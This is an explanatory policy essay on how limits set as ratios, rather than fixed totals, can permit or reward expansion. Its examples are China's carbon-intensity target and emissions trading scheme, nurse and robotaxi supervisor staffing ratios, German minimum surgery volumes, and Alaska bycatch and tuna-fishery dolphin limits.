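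Three specialists at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, a Beijing think tank, defend the change in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They argue that it puts process emissions from cement, steel and chemicals under a binding domestic target for the first time. They also warn against calculating emissions backwards from GDP, because statisticians revise GDP figures. They estimate the fall under the old measure at 13% to 15%.

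The wider coverage improves future targets, but it is a poor reason to judge the previous five years by a measure that the government adopted at the end of them. Even the specialists' estimate falls at least three percentage points short of 18%, and they concede that the timing makes the result look better.

The two sides also disagree about the coal-to-chemicals industry, which turns coal into products such as methanol and plastics. The specialists say the new measure covers the industry, but Myllyvirta thinks the official figures miss some of its emissions. If Myllyvirta is right, a new chemical plant could add its full value to GDP but only part of its carbon to the emissions total, and expanding the industry would make the target easier to meet. China's next transparency report to the United Nations, due by the end of 2026, should clarify the method.

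The change matters for China's pledge to cut carbon per unit of GDP by more than 65% from its 2005 level by 2030. Patel reports that under the old measure, the new plan would have needed a 23% cut to meet the pledge. At 5% growth, emissions would have had to fall by about 2%. The specialists reply that progress on the pledge will be assessed from China's full emissions inventories, which the new domestic measure does not alter.

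### Growth that China wanted anyway

In principle, China could meet the target by expanding its economy. Suppose the average unit of GDP emitted 100 units of carbon in 2025, so the limit for 2030 is 83, and a new software firm emits 20 per unit of GDP. Each unit of GDP from the firm adds 20 to emissions and 83 to allowed emissions, which leaves 63 for steel mills and power stations.

But governments want more software firms even without a carbon target. China has pursued growth for decades for other reasons, and there is no sign that officials raise their growth plans to improve the carbon ratio. At the national level, the target permits expansion without causing it, much as a limit on the accident rate lets airlines add flights.

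Provincial governments also have carbon targets, and economic growth has had a large effect on which provinces meet them. Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared 30 provinces in *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control*. Between 2016 and 2020, emissions grew relatively slowly in Tianjin and Heilongjiang, but both missed their targets because their economies also grew slowly. In the next period, Shanxi and Inner Mongolia were on course or had already met their targets although their emissions grew rapidly, because their GDP grew even faster. Only Chongqing, Hebei and Guangdong had both cut their emissions by 2023 and stayed on course.

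A provincial governor therefore gets credit for growth but not for a slump that cuts emissions. This does not show that any province sought growth in order to comply, since the governor of a coal province has many other reasons to welcome a boom.

China's emissions have recently grown less than the target allows. Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* reports that emissions from fossil fuels and cement peaked in March 2024 and have been roughly flat for more than two years. If emissions stayed flat until 2030 and GDP grew by 5% a year, carbon per unit of GDP would fall by about 22%, comfortably more than the target requires. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects energy emissions to peak before 2030 and then fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026*. The growth of wind and solar power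 would explain such a fall better than the target would, since China could meet the target even if emissions rose.

### Allowances that grow with output

The argument that a ratio-based limit rewards expansion is much stronger for China's emissions trading scheme, which began operating in 2021. The scheme now covers 3,680 large emitters in power, steel, cement and aluminium, according to Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026). Together they emit about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than 65% of the national total.

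Each plant must hand over one allowance for every tonne it emits. IEA's *The Role of China's ETS in Power Sector Decarbonisation* explains how the government calculates the number of free allowances for a power plant:

allowances = benchmark × electricity generated

The benchmark is a set amount of carbon per unit of electricity, and it differs by fuel and technology. The European Union and California instead fix the total number of allowances in advance.

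Suppose the benchmark is 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour and an allowance costs 60 yuan (about $9), close to the average price in 2025. A plant that emits 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour needs 42 yuan of allowances for each extra megawatt-hour but receives 48 yuan of them, so it gains 6 yuan. A plant that emits 0.9 tonnes needs 54 yuan of allowances and receives the same 48 yuan, so it loses 6 yuan. Under a fixed cap, extra output earns no extra allowances, so the two plants would pay the full 42 and 54 yuan.

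The scheme therefore pays both plants 48 yuan per megawatt-hour for output, the same kind of subsidy that California's fuel standard creates. Because coal plants have their own benchmarks, an efficient coal plant can profit from running more even when a gas plant would emit less.

Before trading began, Goulder, Long and colleagues modelled the scheme's effect on the power sector in *China's Unconventional Nationwide CO₂ Emissions Trading System* (2020). They found that the subsidy leads some plants to produce more. In their main scenario, the scheme costs 47% more than a fixed cap that achieves the same reduction in emissions, largely because power companies rely too little on cutting output. Trading also saves less money than it would under a cap.

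Total emissions still fall in this scenario, so the output subsidy makes the reduction more expensive but doesn't cancel it. Goulder and colleagues estimate that the environmental benefits are about three times the costs if avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth $44. They also see advantages in the ratio, which adjusts automatically to the business cycle and raises electricity prices less than a cap would, so less production is likely to move to places outside the scheme.

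*China's Nationwide CO2 Emissions Trading System* (Goulder, Long and colleagues, 2023) used a later model of the whole economy to test two changes to the system. Replacing the four electricity benchmarks with one would cut costs by 34%, but would also make income losses much more uneven across provinces. Auctioning some of the allowances would cut costs by at least 30%. Allowances that a plant has to buy at auction do not reward it for producing more.

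For now, the government is keeping the link to output. Under its allocation plan for 2025 and 2026, free allowances still depend on carbon per unit of product, as Kou (2026) reported in *People's Daily*. Xinhua's Korean service (2026) reports that the environmental plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a target of cutting carbon per unit of covered products by about 3%. With exactly that cut, the plants' emissions would still rise if output grew by more than about 0.6% a year.

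### Why the government prefers a ratio

Under an older system of limits on energy use, Chinese provinces had targets for both total energy use and energy use per unit of GDP. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, revised this system in its *Plan for Improving the Dual Control of Energy Intensity and Total Energy Consumption* (2021), complaining that the management of totals lacked flexibility. It proposed to control the ratio strictly and allow more leeway on the total, so that energy shortages would not hold back economic development or better living standards.

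Kellogg's case for limits that move with output rests on the same concern, which is serious for a country whose electricity demand may grow by 5% a year. But the room for emissions to grow disappears when growth slows. At 3% growth, the 17% target requires emissions to fall by almost 4%, even though a slowing economy may leave less money to replace old plants. When China fell behind on its previous target, the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, partly blamed the pandemic and trade tensions.

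The government had a separate reason for replacing energy with carbon in the ratio. Under a limit on energy, solar power counts the same as coal power. Li and colleagues cite Guangxi, a southern region that missed its energy target for 2016 to 2020 even though its carbon emissions from energy fell by 2%. Many provinces with rising emissions met their targets.

### From a ratio to a total

The government plans to move gradually to limits on total emissions. It calls the new system "dual control" because it covers both total emissions and carbon per unit of GDP. According to *Basic Questions and Answers on the Dual Control of Carbon Emissions* (Liu and Qin, 2025), the official timetable makes the ratio the main control and the total secondary from 2026 to 2030. The order reverses once emissions have peaked.

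Provinces are due to draw up carbon budgets during the first phase, but they will calculate these budgets from their targets for carbon per unit of GDP and adjust the budgets along the way. If a province can raise its budget whenever GDP grows faster than forecast, the budget still works as a ratio limit. The government intends to hold provinces to fixed totals only from the following five-year plan, which starts in 2031.

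In August 2025, China's leadership issued guidelines that call for the country's carbon trading scheme to cap total emissions from 2027 in industries whose emissions are relatively stable. ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets, notes in *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap and expand scope* that higher production in those industries will then no longer automatically bring more allowances. By 2030, the scheme is meant to be a cap-and-trade system that combines free allowances with auctions.

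Some companies would welcome a cap. An industry participant with aluminium smelters in southwest China told S&P Global that under a cap, a smelter could meet its obligations by cutting production when necessary. Cutting production helps little under the present rule, because the smelter's allowances fall along with its emissions.

Starting with stable industries is politically sensible, but caps matter least there, because a limit on the ratio and a limit on the total have similar effects when output barely changes. The difference is greatest in a fast-growing industry such as chemicals, which the trading scheme does not yet cover. In a paper on setting caps for the scheme, ASPI (2023) proposed applying both kinds of limit from 2026 to 2030, with a cap on the total that starts loose and tightens over time. A loose cap would not constrain emissions in ordinary years, but it would stop them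 from rising indefinitely with output.

China has already made one international pledge on its total emissions, which is to cut economy-wide greenhouse gas emissions to 7% to 10% below their peak by 2035. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) quotes the vice environment minister, Li Gao, describing this as the country's first absolute target of this breadth. CREA points out that the government has not specified how high the peak may be. Until emissions peak, the pledge has the same weakness as any limit based on a future year, because each extra 100 million tonnes at the peak would allow another 90 to 93 million tonnes in 2035.

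## Staffing ratios and minimum caseloads

A Chinese power plant can earn more carbon allowances by generating more electricity. A ratio works much better as a limit on patients per nurse, because a hospital ward doesn't decide how many people fall ill. It works differently again for a robotaxi company that must have a remote supervisor for every few driverless cars, since the company chooses how many cars to run. Some countries also require hospitals to perform a minimum number of certain operations each year, which could give surgeons a reason to operate on people who don't need it.

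### Patients per nurse

California has set minimum nurse staffing for hospitals since 2004. A nurse on a general medical or surgical ward may care for at most five patients, and a nurse in intensive care for at most two. The Australian state of Queensland introduced its first ratios in 2016. Wards covered by the ratios must have at least one nurse for every four patients on day shifts.

These rules rely on evidence that patients are more likely to die when each nurse looks after more of them, and don't measure harm themselves. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of research on safe staffing, describes a 35-study review that found strong evidence of this link. But almost all the studies compared staffing and outcomes at a single point in time, so the better-staffed hospitals may have had fewer deaths for other reasons, such as healthier patients.

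*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, reports a 59% lower risk of death among patients who had more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed. An effect that large is hard to believe. Sicker patients needed more nursing hours, so a ward could count as understaffed partly because its patients were very ill, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this.

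Queensland offers better evidence because researchers could compare hospitals before and after the law. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) studied 27 hospitals that had to meet the ratios and 28 that did not. Two years after the law took effect, mortality had fallen significantly in the first group and had not changed significantly in the second, according to Physician's Weekly (2021). India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions* reports that for each reduction of one patient per nurse, the chance of death fell by 7% and the average stay by 3%.

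The state did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, and its health department commissioned the research. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't prove that the groups differed. Still, a 7% effect is plausible, and the older studies found effects in the same direction.

### Turning patients away

A limit of four patients per nurse does not cap the number of patients. A hospital that hires 100 more nurses for a shift may treat 400 more people, and if each has a 2% risk of dying, the hospital should expect eight more deaths. Few people would see this as a flaw in the rule, because the 400 would have been ill anyway and would probably have done worse without hospital care.

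The Queensland study covered 231,902 patients before the law and 257,253 afterwards, an increase of 11%. If total deaths had been capped at the earlier level, the hospitals would have had to cut the risk of death per patient by about 10%. A hospital that could not do this would have been tempted to refuse the sickest patients, who would then have died somewhere else.

A ratio can also lead a hospital to turn people away. Suppose a ward has 28 patients and seven nurses, just meeting a limit of four patients per nurse, and then one nurse calls in sick. If the ward can't find a replacement, it must move four patients to comply. If each patient has a 2% risk of dying at full staffing and the Queensland figure of 7% per patient holds, keeping all 28 patients with six nurses would raise expected deaths from 0.56 to about 0.59. Moving four patients would lead to fewer expected deaths only if their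 risk elsewhere stayed below about 2.7%.

A bed on a fully staffed ward next door would meet that condition, but a long wait in an ambulance might not. The ward would comply either way, because the ratio includes only patients on the ward. A nurse ratio therefore works best where hospitals have spare staff, or where the regulator also tracks waiting times and deaths outside the ward.

### Cars per supervisor

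Robotaxi companies employ people in offices to help their cars with unusual situations. Wong describes this work at the Chinese company Pony.ai in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. When a car reaches a closed road, for example, an operator looks at the scene and suggests another route, but the car does the driving. Operators also call passengers who haven't fastened their seat belts.

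The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully autonomous taxis to operate without a safety officer on board if the city government approves. The company must then have at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Local authorities may set stricter requirements, but the guidelines do not limit fleet size.

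In practice, companies now operate with far fewer people. Human Progress, a website that tracks improvements in living standards, reports that China has loosened the requirement and that Pony.ai had reached 20 vehicles per remote operator by early 2025, with a target of 30 by the end of that year. Wong reports that the US company Waymo had about 70 agents on duty in February 2026 for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. Goldman Sachs puts the current industry figure at only six vehicles per person and expects it to reach 26 by 2035.

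Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June 2026, according to the car industry news service AutoTechInsight. The table shows how many people a fleet of that size would need at each ratio.

| Ratio | Vehicles per person | People needed for 1,975 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese guidelines, 2023 | 3 | 659 |
| Goldman Sachs, current estimate | 6 | 330 |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20 | 99 |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast for 2035 | 26 | 76 |
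| Pony.ai, target for end of 2025 | 30 | 66 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | 46 |

Some of the variation may come from whether each source counts all employees or only those on duty. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. At that rate, Waymo's 70 agents on duty would correspond to almost 300 employees, or about ten vehicles per employee. A regulator has to specify which count a limit uses, because a limit of three vehicles per employed supervisor would allow almost 13 for each supervisor on duty.

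A staffing ratio also needs a definition of who counts as a supervisor. New operators at Pony.ai train for about a month and then usually work alongside an experienced colleague for six more months. If trainees counted towards the ratio, a company could meet it by hiring people who couldn't yet handle an emergency. The Chinese guidelines try to prevent this by requiring training and professional qualifications.

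### What each new hire allows

Suppose a company has 100 supervisors and 300 vehicles under the three-to-one limit, and each vehicle crashes 0.2 times a year on average. That makes 60 crashes a year. If the company hires another 100 supervisors, the limit allows it to add 300 vehicles. At the same crash rate, the larger fleet would have 120 crashes a year. To keep the total at 60, the company would have to halve the crash rate.

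A company that grows from V vehicles to V + 300 must reduce its crashes per vehicle to V/(V + 300) of the old rate to keep total crashes level. For a company with 3,000 vehicles, that is a cut of only 9%. But Goldman Sachs expects the world's commercial robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to a million in 2030. For total crashes to stay the same, crashes per vehicle would have to fall by more than 99%.

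From July 2027, China will require automated driving systems to match the safety of human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is a per-unit limit. A robotaxi that just meets it adds crashes if its passengers would otherwise have taken the metro, but not if it replaces a human-driven taxi. Total crashes may still fall if robotaxis replace more dangerous human drivers.

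The staffing rule permits this growth but does not reward it. California's fuel standard pays suppliers to sell more clean fuel, whereas a robotaxi company gains no extra room under its limit by adding cars. Each car requires a third of a supervisor, so if a supervisor costs $60,000 a year, the rule adds $20,000 to the yearly cost of running each car and works like a tax on expansion. At 30 cars per supervisor, the added cost falls to $2,000. It may be negligible where the supervisor is itself software, as in some fleets of AI agents.

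No study has shown that a supervisor ratio caused a company to expand, and there is little reason to expect that a ratio would, because companies add robotaxis to earn fares. A regulator's loosening of the ratio probably affects fleet size more than hiring does, because moving from three vehicles per supervisor to 30 lets the same staff cover ten times as many cars.

### When all the cars stop at once

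A high ratio of cars to supervisors works well if cars need help at different times, but it can fail badly if they all need help at once. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

Suppose every car in a fleet stops and each needs ten minutes of a supervisor's time. At three cars per supervisor, the last passenger gets help within half an hour. At 20, the wait is up to three hours and 20 minutes, and at 30 it is five hours. These waits are the same for a fleet of 60 cars as for one of 6,000, but the larger fleet would block far more roads and might stop ambulances or tow trucks from getting through. Keeping the whole incident to a size the city can handle requires a limit on the number of cars, because a ratio limits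 only the queue for each supervisor.

After the Wuhan outage, China reportedly imposed such a limit, at least temporarily. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* cites a Bloomberg report that the government had stopped issuing new permits. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new pilot projects or enter more cities.

### A minimum number of operations

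Germany requires hospitals to perform a minimum number of certain operations each year. This quota directly requires more of a risky activity. *The effect of minimum volume standards in hospitals (MIVOS)* lists the minimums Germany had adopted by 2022, some to be phased in later. They include 20 pancreatic operations, 50 total knee replacements and 100 breast cancer operations. Canada, England, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States also have such rules.

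Minimum caseloads rest on the idea that surgeons and their teams improve with practice. The German evidence institute IQWiG concluded in *Minimum volumes for total knee replacement (TKR)* (2022) that hospitals and surgeons who replace more knees have fewer complications, repeat operations and deaths. *Impact of suspending minimum volume requirements for knee arthroplasty on hospitals* (de Cruppé, Ortwein and colleagues, 2020) reports an analysis of 1.1 million German knee replacements from 2006 to 2013, in which adjusted death rates were 0.18% in hospitals below the minimum and 0.13% in those above it.

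*Volume-outcome relationship and minimum volume regulations in the German hospital sector* examined seven conditions using data from 2005 to 2007. Hospitals with more cases had lower death rates for oesophageal operations, pancreatic operations and knee replacements, but there was no clear relationship for the other four conditions. Some of the correlation may arise because good hospitals attract more patients. Even if practice does help, a hospital will hardly improve by going from 48 operations to 50.

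Those two operations could be very valuable to the hospital, though. *Perspective of potential patients on the hospital volume-outcome relationship* notes that a German hospital must perform 50 knee replacements a year for public health insurers to pay for them. Suppose a hospital earns a profit of €1,000 on each and has done 47 by December. Three more would earn €3,000 directly, plus another €50,000 if they secure the right to do 50 next year, or almost €18,000 each. A hospital that has already done 80 has no such incentive, and one that has done only 20 is unlikely to reach 50.

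### Did German hospitals replace more knees?

Germany introduced the minimum of 50 knee replacements in 2006, suspended it in October 2011 while hospitals challenged it in court, and restored it in 2015. The suspension served as an unplanned test, and De Cruppé and colleagues counted the operations before, during and after it.

| Year | Minimum of 50 in force? | Total knee replacements |
|---|---|---|
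| 2004 | No | 110,349 |
| 2008 | Yes | 146,318 |
| 2010 | Yes | 146,747 |
| 2012 | No | 133,948 |
| 2013 | No | 127,192 |
| 2014 | No | 130,804 |
| 2015 | Yes | 134,224 |
| 2017 | Yes | 148,160 |

Operations fell by 11% between 2010 and 2014, then rose by 13% by 2017. Almost 100 hospitals that had met the minimum dropped below 50 cases once it no longer applied. De Cruppé and colleagues conclude that the rule seems to increase the number of knee replacements. The regulator intended the rule to move patients from small hospitals to large ones, but hospitals mostly seem to have adjusted their own caseloads.

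The first rise, between 2004 and 2008, is weak evidence because Germany was also changing how it paid hospitals. Sundmacher and a co-author found that the new system, which paid a set amount per case, substantially increased orthopaedic surgery. The later fall and rise are harder to attribute to other causes, since payment rules and surgical methods did not change suddenly in those years. But a change in how hospitals recorded cases accounts for about half of the 8% drop in 2012, and the study had no comparison group because the suspension applied to the whole country.

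The size of the fall is also hard to attribute to the incentive just described. In the hospitals that de Cruppé and colleagues could follow over time, operations fell by about 16,300 between 2010 and 2014. If the hospitals that dropped below 50 had averaged 60 operations in 2010, the hospitals that stayed above the minimum would account for about nine-tenths of the fall. Even if the first group had averaged 100, the second group would account for about two-thirds. Most hospitals in the second group were probably too far above 50 for the rule to affect them much. The minimum probably led some hospitals to operate more, but it seems unlikely to have caused most of the national change.

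If the rule did cause most of the change, it may have increased total deaths while lowering the death rate per operation. Hospitals below the minimum treated 2,837 patients in 2010 and 7,643 in 2013. With a difference in death rates of 0.05 percentage points, treating those extra 4,800 patients in larger hospitals would prevent about two deaths a year. The roughly 17,000 operations that were added under the rule and disappeared after it ended would involve about 17 deaths at the average rate of 0.10%.

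This comparison leaves out complications, which are much more common than deaths, and the benefits of the operation. Most people are glad to have a new knee, although almost one in five is dissatisfied and has continuing pain and poor function. Still, the comparison shows why a regulator judging whether a minimum caseload works has to look at how many people had surgery as well as how well the surgery went.

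### Bladder surgery in the Netherlands

The Dutch evidence is more reassuring. In 2010 the Dutch Urology Association set a minimum of ten bladder removals a year for each hospital, and in 2015 it raised the minimum to 20. Nuijens, van Hoogstraten and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Volume Standards*, looked for signs that hospitals close to the minimum were removing bladders unnecessarily. If they were, more of their patients should have had tumours for which guidelines don't normally recommend the operation, and there might also have been a rush of operations at the end of the year.

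Operations were spread evenly over the four quarters, but this is only weak evidence that hospitals did not add operations to reach the minimum caseload. The association judges hospitals on three-year averages, so they have less incentive to rush at the end of any one year.

The results on tumours are more mixed than the study's conclusion suggests. In hospitals just below the first minimum, the share of operations for early tumours that had not reached the bladder muscle rose from 10% to 12%, which could easily be chance. In high-volume hospitals, the share fell from 14% to 9%. Relative to high-volume hospitals, the share in hospitals near the minimum therefore rose by about 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly five points. This is consistent with the rule having encouraged unnecessary surgery, although most of the difference came from the fall in high-volume hospitals.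 After the second minimum, the relative share fell slightly, but only six hospitals were close enough to that minimum to include.

Nuijens and colleagues found no convincing evidence of an unwanted incentive, which seems a fair reading overall. But they cite interviews in which Dutch surgeons said such behaviour sometimes occurs, and their data could not show what individual surgeons did.

The Dutch rule achieved its main purpose. The share of patients whose hospital performed at least 20 bladder removals a year rose from 11% in 2006 to 90% in 2017, and the number of hospitals performing the operation fell from 86 in 2008 to 36 in 2018. In Germany, many hospitals kept operating below the minimums, some under recognised exemptions such as emergencies. *Krankenhausindividuelle Prognosen, Evaluation der Mindestmengenregelung im Zeitverlauf 2016-2021 und Modellierung von Kooperationsregionen*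 (De Cruppé, Ji and Geraedts, 2026) covers four types of operation and reports that between 10% and 50% of hospitals fell short, depending on the operation. Compliance had barely changed since the 2006 to 2010 period.

### Who controls the denominator

The type of surgery may also explain why the two countries' results differ. A death rate is deaths divided by operations, and surgeons have more control over the number of operations for knees than for bladders. Removing a bladder is a drastic step, and guidelines tie it to the stage of the cancer. Whether to replace a knee depends much more on how the patient describes the pain and how keen the surgeon is to operate. De Cruppé and colleagues cite research in which population changes accounted for only 8.3 percentage points of the 21.6% rise in German knee replacements between 2005 and 2011.

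A regulator considering a ratio limit should therefore ask whether the regulated party decides how much of the activity takes place. A robotaxi company does, so a limit per car or per supervisor leaves total crashes largely up to the company. An emergency ward mostly doesn't, so a ratio is much safer there. A hospital that offers planned surgery is in between, since it doesn't control how many people have arthritis but can choose to operate on milder cases.

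The regulator should also consider what happens to people who go unserved. Someone who can't get a robotaxi because the city has capped the fleet can usually take another taxi or a bus, but someone who can't get a hospital bed may die, and the hospital's figures will not include that death. A firm limit on the total is therefore much easier to justify for robotaxis than for hospital admissions.

Minimum caseloads can force patients who live near small hospitals to travel farther. One study from before the German knee rule estimated that a minimum of 50 would send 13% of patients to a different hospital, and a minimum of 100 would send 31%. For some of them, especially in rural areas, the longer journey could outweigh a small reduction in risk.

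Germany is raising its minimum for knee replacements to 100 for 2028 and 2029 and to 150 from 2030, with exceptions where local access is at risk, according to DocCheck, a German medical website. De Cruppé and colleagues had suggested that a much higher minimum would make it harder for hospitals to comply by operating more. A hospital with 60 cases would indeed have to more than double its caseload to reach 150. But German hospitals that replaced knees averaged about 135 replacements in 2017, so many medium-sized hospitals could be close enough to 150 to reach it by operating more. If they do this by operating on more patients whose need for surgery is doubtful, the new rule could cause more unnecessary surgery than the old one.

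## Bycatch percentages and fixed dolphin limits in fisheries

The skipper of a trawler can decide how much flounder to catch, whereas a hospital can't decide how many people have worn-out knees. In Alaska, the flounder catch also determines how much of certain other species the vessel may keep. Tuna fleets in the eastern Pacific faced a similar limit on their dolphin death rate until a 1992 agreement limited each vessel to a fixed number of dolphin deaths per year.

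### Topping off

Fishing gear also catches species the crew is not targeting, called bycatch. When a species' yearly limit is too small to support its own fishery, the US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) bans vessels from targeting it. A vessel fishing for something else may still keep some, up to a percentage of the target fish on board. NMFS's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska; Revise Maximum Retainable Amounts* (2015) describes this percentage as a compromise, because a low one forces crews to throw fish overboard while a high one encourages them to target the restricted species.

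The percentage for skates, flat relatives of sharks, was 20% in the Gulf of Alaska until 2016. A vessel with 60 tonnes of flounder could keep 12 tonnes of skate. To keep 20 tonnes of skate, it needed 100 tonnes of flounder.

Suppose a crew catches one tonne of skate by accident for every 100 tonnes of flounder. The allowance then leaves room for another 19 tonnes of skate, which the crew can legally catch by towing its net where skates gather, a practice called topping off. If the crew wants still more skate, it can catch more flounder, since every five extra tonnes of flounder raise the allowance by one tonne.

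The percentage applies only to fish that the vessel keeps. If it allows 20 tonnes of skate, a crew that catches 30 tonnes can comply by throwing ten overboard. But NMFS also sets a yearly limit on the total catch of each kind of skate, and discarded fish count towards it.

### Detours for sablefish

Ackley and Heifetz (2001), in *Fishing Practices Under Maximum Retainable Bycatch Rates in Alaska’s Groundfish Fisheries*, looked for topping off in onboard observers' records from 1994 to 1996. Trawlers in the Gulf of Alaska could keep sablefish only as bycatch. Ackley and Heifetz searched for vessels that made a series of rockfish hauls, switched to sablefish for a few hauls and then went back to rockfish. They also mapped the hauls, since a vessel that travels a long way to a known sablefish area is probably not catching sablefish by accident.

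One vessel travelled between 120 and 380 kilometres to make five sablefish hauls before returning to rockfish. Several others repeatedly moved 50 to 60 kilometres or more between a rockfish area and a sablefish area. In July 1996, 28 of the 48 vessels observed made at least one haul that was mainly sablefish. Not all of these vessels were topping off. The map showed that one vessel with a suspicious sequence of hauls had moved only 10 to 15 kilometres.

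Vessel operators had a strong motive to catch more rockfish, because doing so let them keep more sablefish. In 1996, trawl-caught sablefish sold for $1.70 a pound and rockfish for an average of $0.15. At those prices, the 1994 allowance of 15% would have let a vessel keep up to 25.5 cents' worth of sablefish for each pound of rockfish. The right to keep sablefish could therefore be worth more than the rockfish itself, before subtracting the cost of catching the sablefish. The 7% allowance in force by 1997 reduced this value to about 12 cents.

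This gave vessels a reason to catch more rockfish, but rockfish also had total limits. In 1995, the season for Pacific ocean perch, a common rockfish, opened in the central Gulf on 3 July and closed on 6 July. Any extra perch one vessel caught would mostly have reduced what other vessels could catch.

The total limits on rockfish therefore also capped how much sablefish the fleet could keep. This protects sablefish only if the cap is low enough, and Ackley and Heifetz report that catches in the central Gulf often exceeded the sablefish quota for vessels targeting other fish.

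They also investigated reports of topping off with two valuable rockfish species in the Aleutian Islands and found no strong evidence of it. The target species and the restricted species lived in the same places there, so they could not use a map to tell deliberate catches from accidental ones. NMFS reduced the allowance for these species anyway, partly to give vessels less incentive to target them, according to its *Environmental Assessment and Regulatory Impact Review for a Regulatory Amendment*.

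### What happened when crews couldn't keep skates

The evidence on skates is stronger because NMFS twice banned vessels in the central Gulf from keeping big skates, the largest species. NMFS's *Revising Skate Maximum Retainable Amounts in the Gulf of Alaska Groundfish Fishery* (2015) compares catches with and without a ban. Between 5 February and 8 May, big skates made up 8.0% of the catch of trawlers targeting arrowtooth flounder and deep-water flatfish in 2012, 7.9% in 2013, and 0.0% in 2014, when a ban was in force.

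These figures include discarded fish, so crews were not just catching the same skates and throwing them overboard. They could evidently avoid big skates almost entirely when they had no reason to catch them.

NMFS says that some crews who appeared to be targeting flounder were really catching it "in order to create a basis for catching valuable skates". A ratio limit rewards this kind of expansion, but its size is unclear. NMFS expected a lower skate allowance to have only a minor effect on catches of target fish, which suggests that most vessels were adding skates to trips they would have made anyway.

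The yearly limit for big skates in the central Gulf was 1,793 tonnes in 2013. At a bycatch allowance of 20%, vessels could have kept that much skate by catching less than 9,000 tonnes of target fish. The fleet had caught almost 1,700 tonnes of skate by early May, when NMFS imposed the ban. By the end of the year, trawlers and hook-and-line vessels had caught about 2,290 tonnes, 28% more than the limit.

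The total limit failed because reaching it stopped vessels from keeping skates but didn't stop them from fishing. Hooks set for halibut still caught skates, and crews had to throw them back. NMFS restricts the other fisheries only when catches approach a higher threshold, the overfishing limit. In 2014 it banned keeping big skates much earlier, on 5 February, and the fleet caught about 92% of that year's limit.

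### From 20% to 5%

The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which proposes fishing rules for Alaska, considered allowances of 15%, 10% and 5%. NMFS's analysis found that 15% or 10% would probably make little difference, so the council chose 5%, which took effect in January 2016. A vessel with 100 tonnes of flounder could then keep only five tonnes of skate, and would need 400 tonnes to keep 20.

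No single percentage suits the whole fleet. Flatfish trawlers can keep their catch of big skates close to zero, so a 5% limit still leaves them room for topping off. But during the bans, big skates made up as much as 6.3% of the catch of hook-and-line vessels fishing for halibut and sablefish. Under a 5% limit, those vessels may have to discard skates they could not avoid.

The allowance also covers all skate species across the Gulf, although the excess catches were of big skates in the centre and longnose skates in the west. A vessel could therefore fill its whole allowance with the species in most trouble. NMFS also warned that vessels already below 5% could catch more skates, especially if lower catches elsewhere raised the price.

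The total limit is still needed even with the smaller allowance. NMFS's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska; Big Skates* (2025) banned vessels in the central Gulf from keeping big skates from 21 November 2025, because the fleet had reached that year's limit. PolicyRisk's *Alaska Bans Big Skate Fishing After Quota Reached* (2025) puts the limit at 1,749 tonnes, close to the 2013 figure, but the ban came more than six months later in the year than in 2013. The lower allowance may well have delayed the ban, but vessels may also have fished less for other species.

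The council has since proposed changing the period over which vessels calculate the percentage. Under the 2015 rules, a vessel had to comply throughout a trip. A crew with ten tonnes of flounder on board and a 5% allowance for skate could keep only half a tonne of skate. If it hauled up two tonnes, it had to throw back 1.5 tonnes, even if it later caught plenty of flounder. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *October 2025 Newsletter* (2025) recommends applying the percentage from one offload to the next for all groundfish. The crew could then keep both tonnes of skate if it had at least 40 tonnes of flounder by the time it unloaded.

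This would reduce waste, but it would also let a crew catch the skates first and then look for enough flounder to cover them. The council did not propose raising any of the percentages.

### Dolphin deaths compared with the American rate

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim beneath herds of dolphins. Crews find the dolphins, surround them with a huge net called a purse seine and catch the tuna below. Each operation is called a set. Crews try to release the dolphins, but some get caught and drown. Rodriguez, Mendes and Hollingshead (1990), in *Report on the First Annual Meeting*, say that dolphin deaths reached 400,000 a year before the United States passed its Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972.

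The US fleet caused almost 90% of those deaths, and from 1981 it had a total limit of 20,500 a year. For foreign fleets, the United States used a ratio instead. To continue exporting yellowfin tuna to the US, a country had to keep its rate of dolphin deaths to at most twice the American rate in 1989 and at most 1.25 times that rate from 1990. NMFS planned to measure the rate in deaths per set.

US vessels killed an average of about four dolphins per set in 1989. Based on that US rate, the 1990 rule would have allowed a foreign fleet to kill an average of five per set, or 25,000 dolphins in 5,000 sets and 50,000 in 10,000 sets.

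A fleet that killed six dolphins per set could also lower its rate to five by adding one set with no deaths for every five it already made. Almost 60% of US sets in 1989 killed no dolphins. There is no evidence that any fleet complied this way, and the extra sets would have been expensive unless they caught enough tuna to cover their cost.

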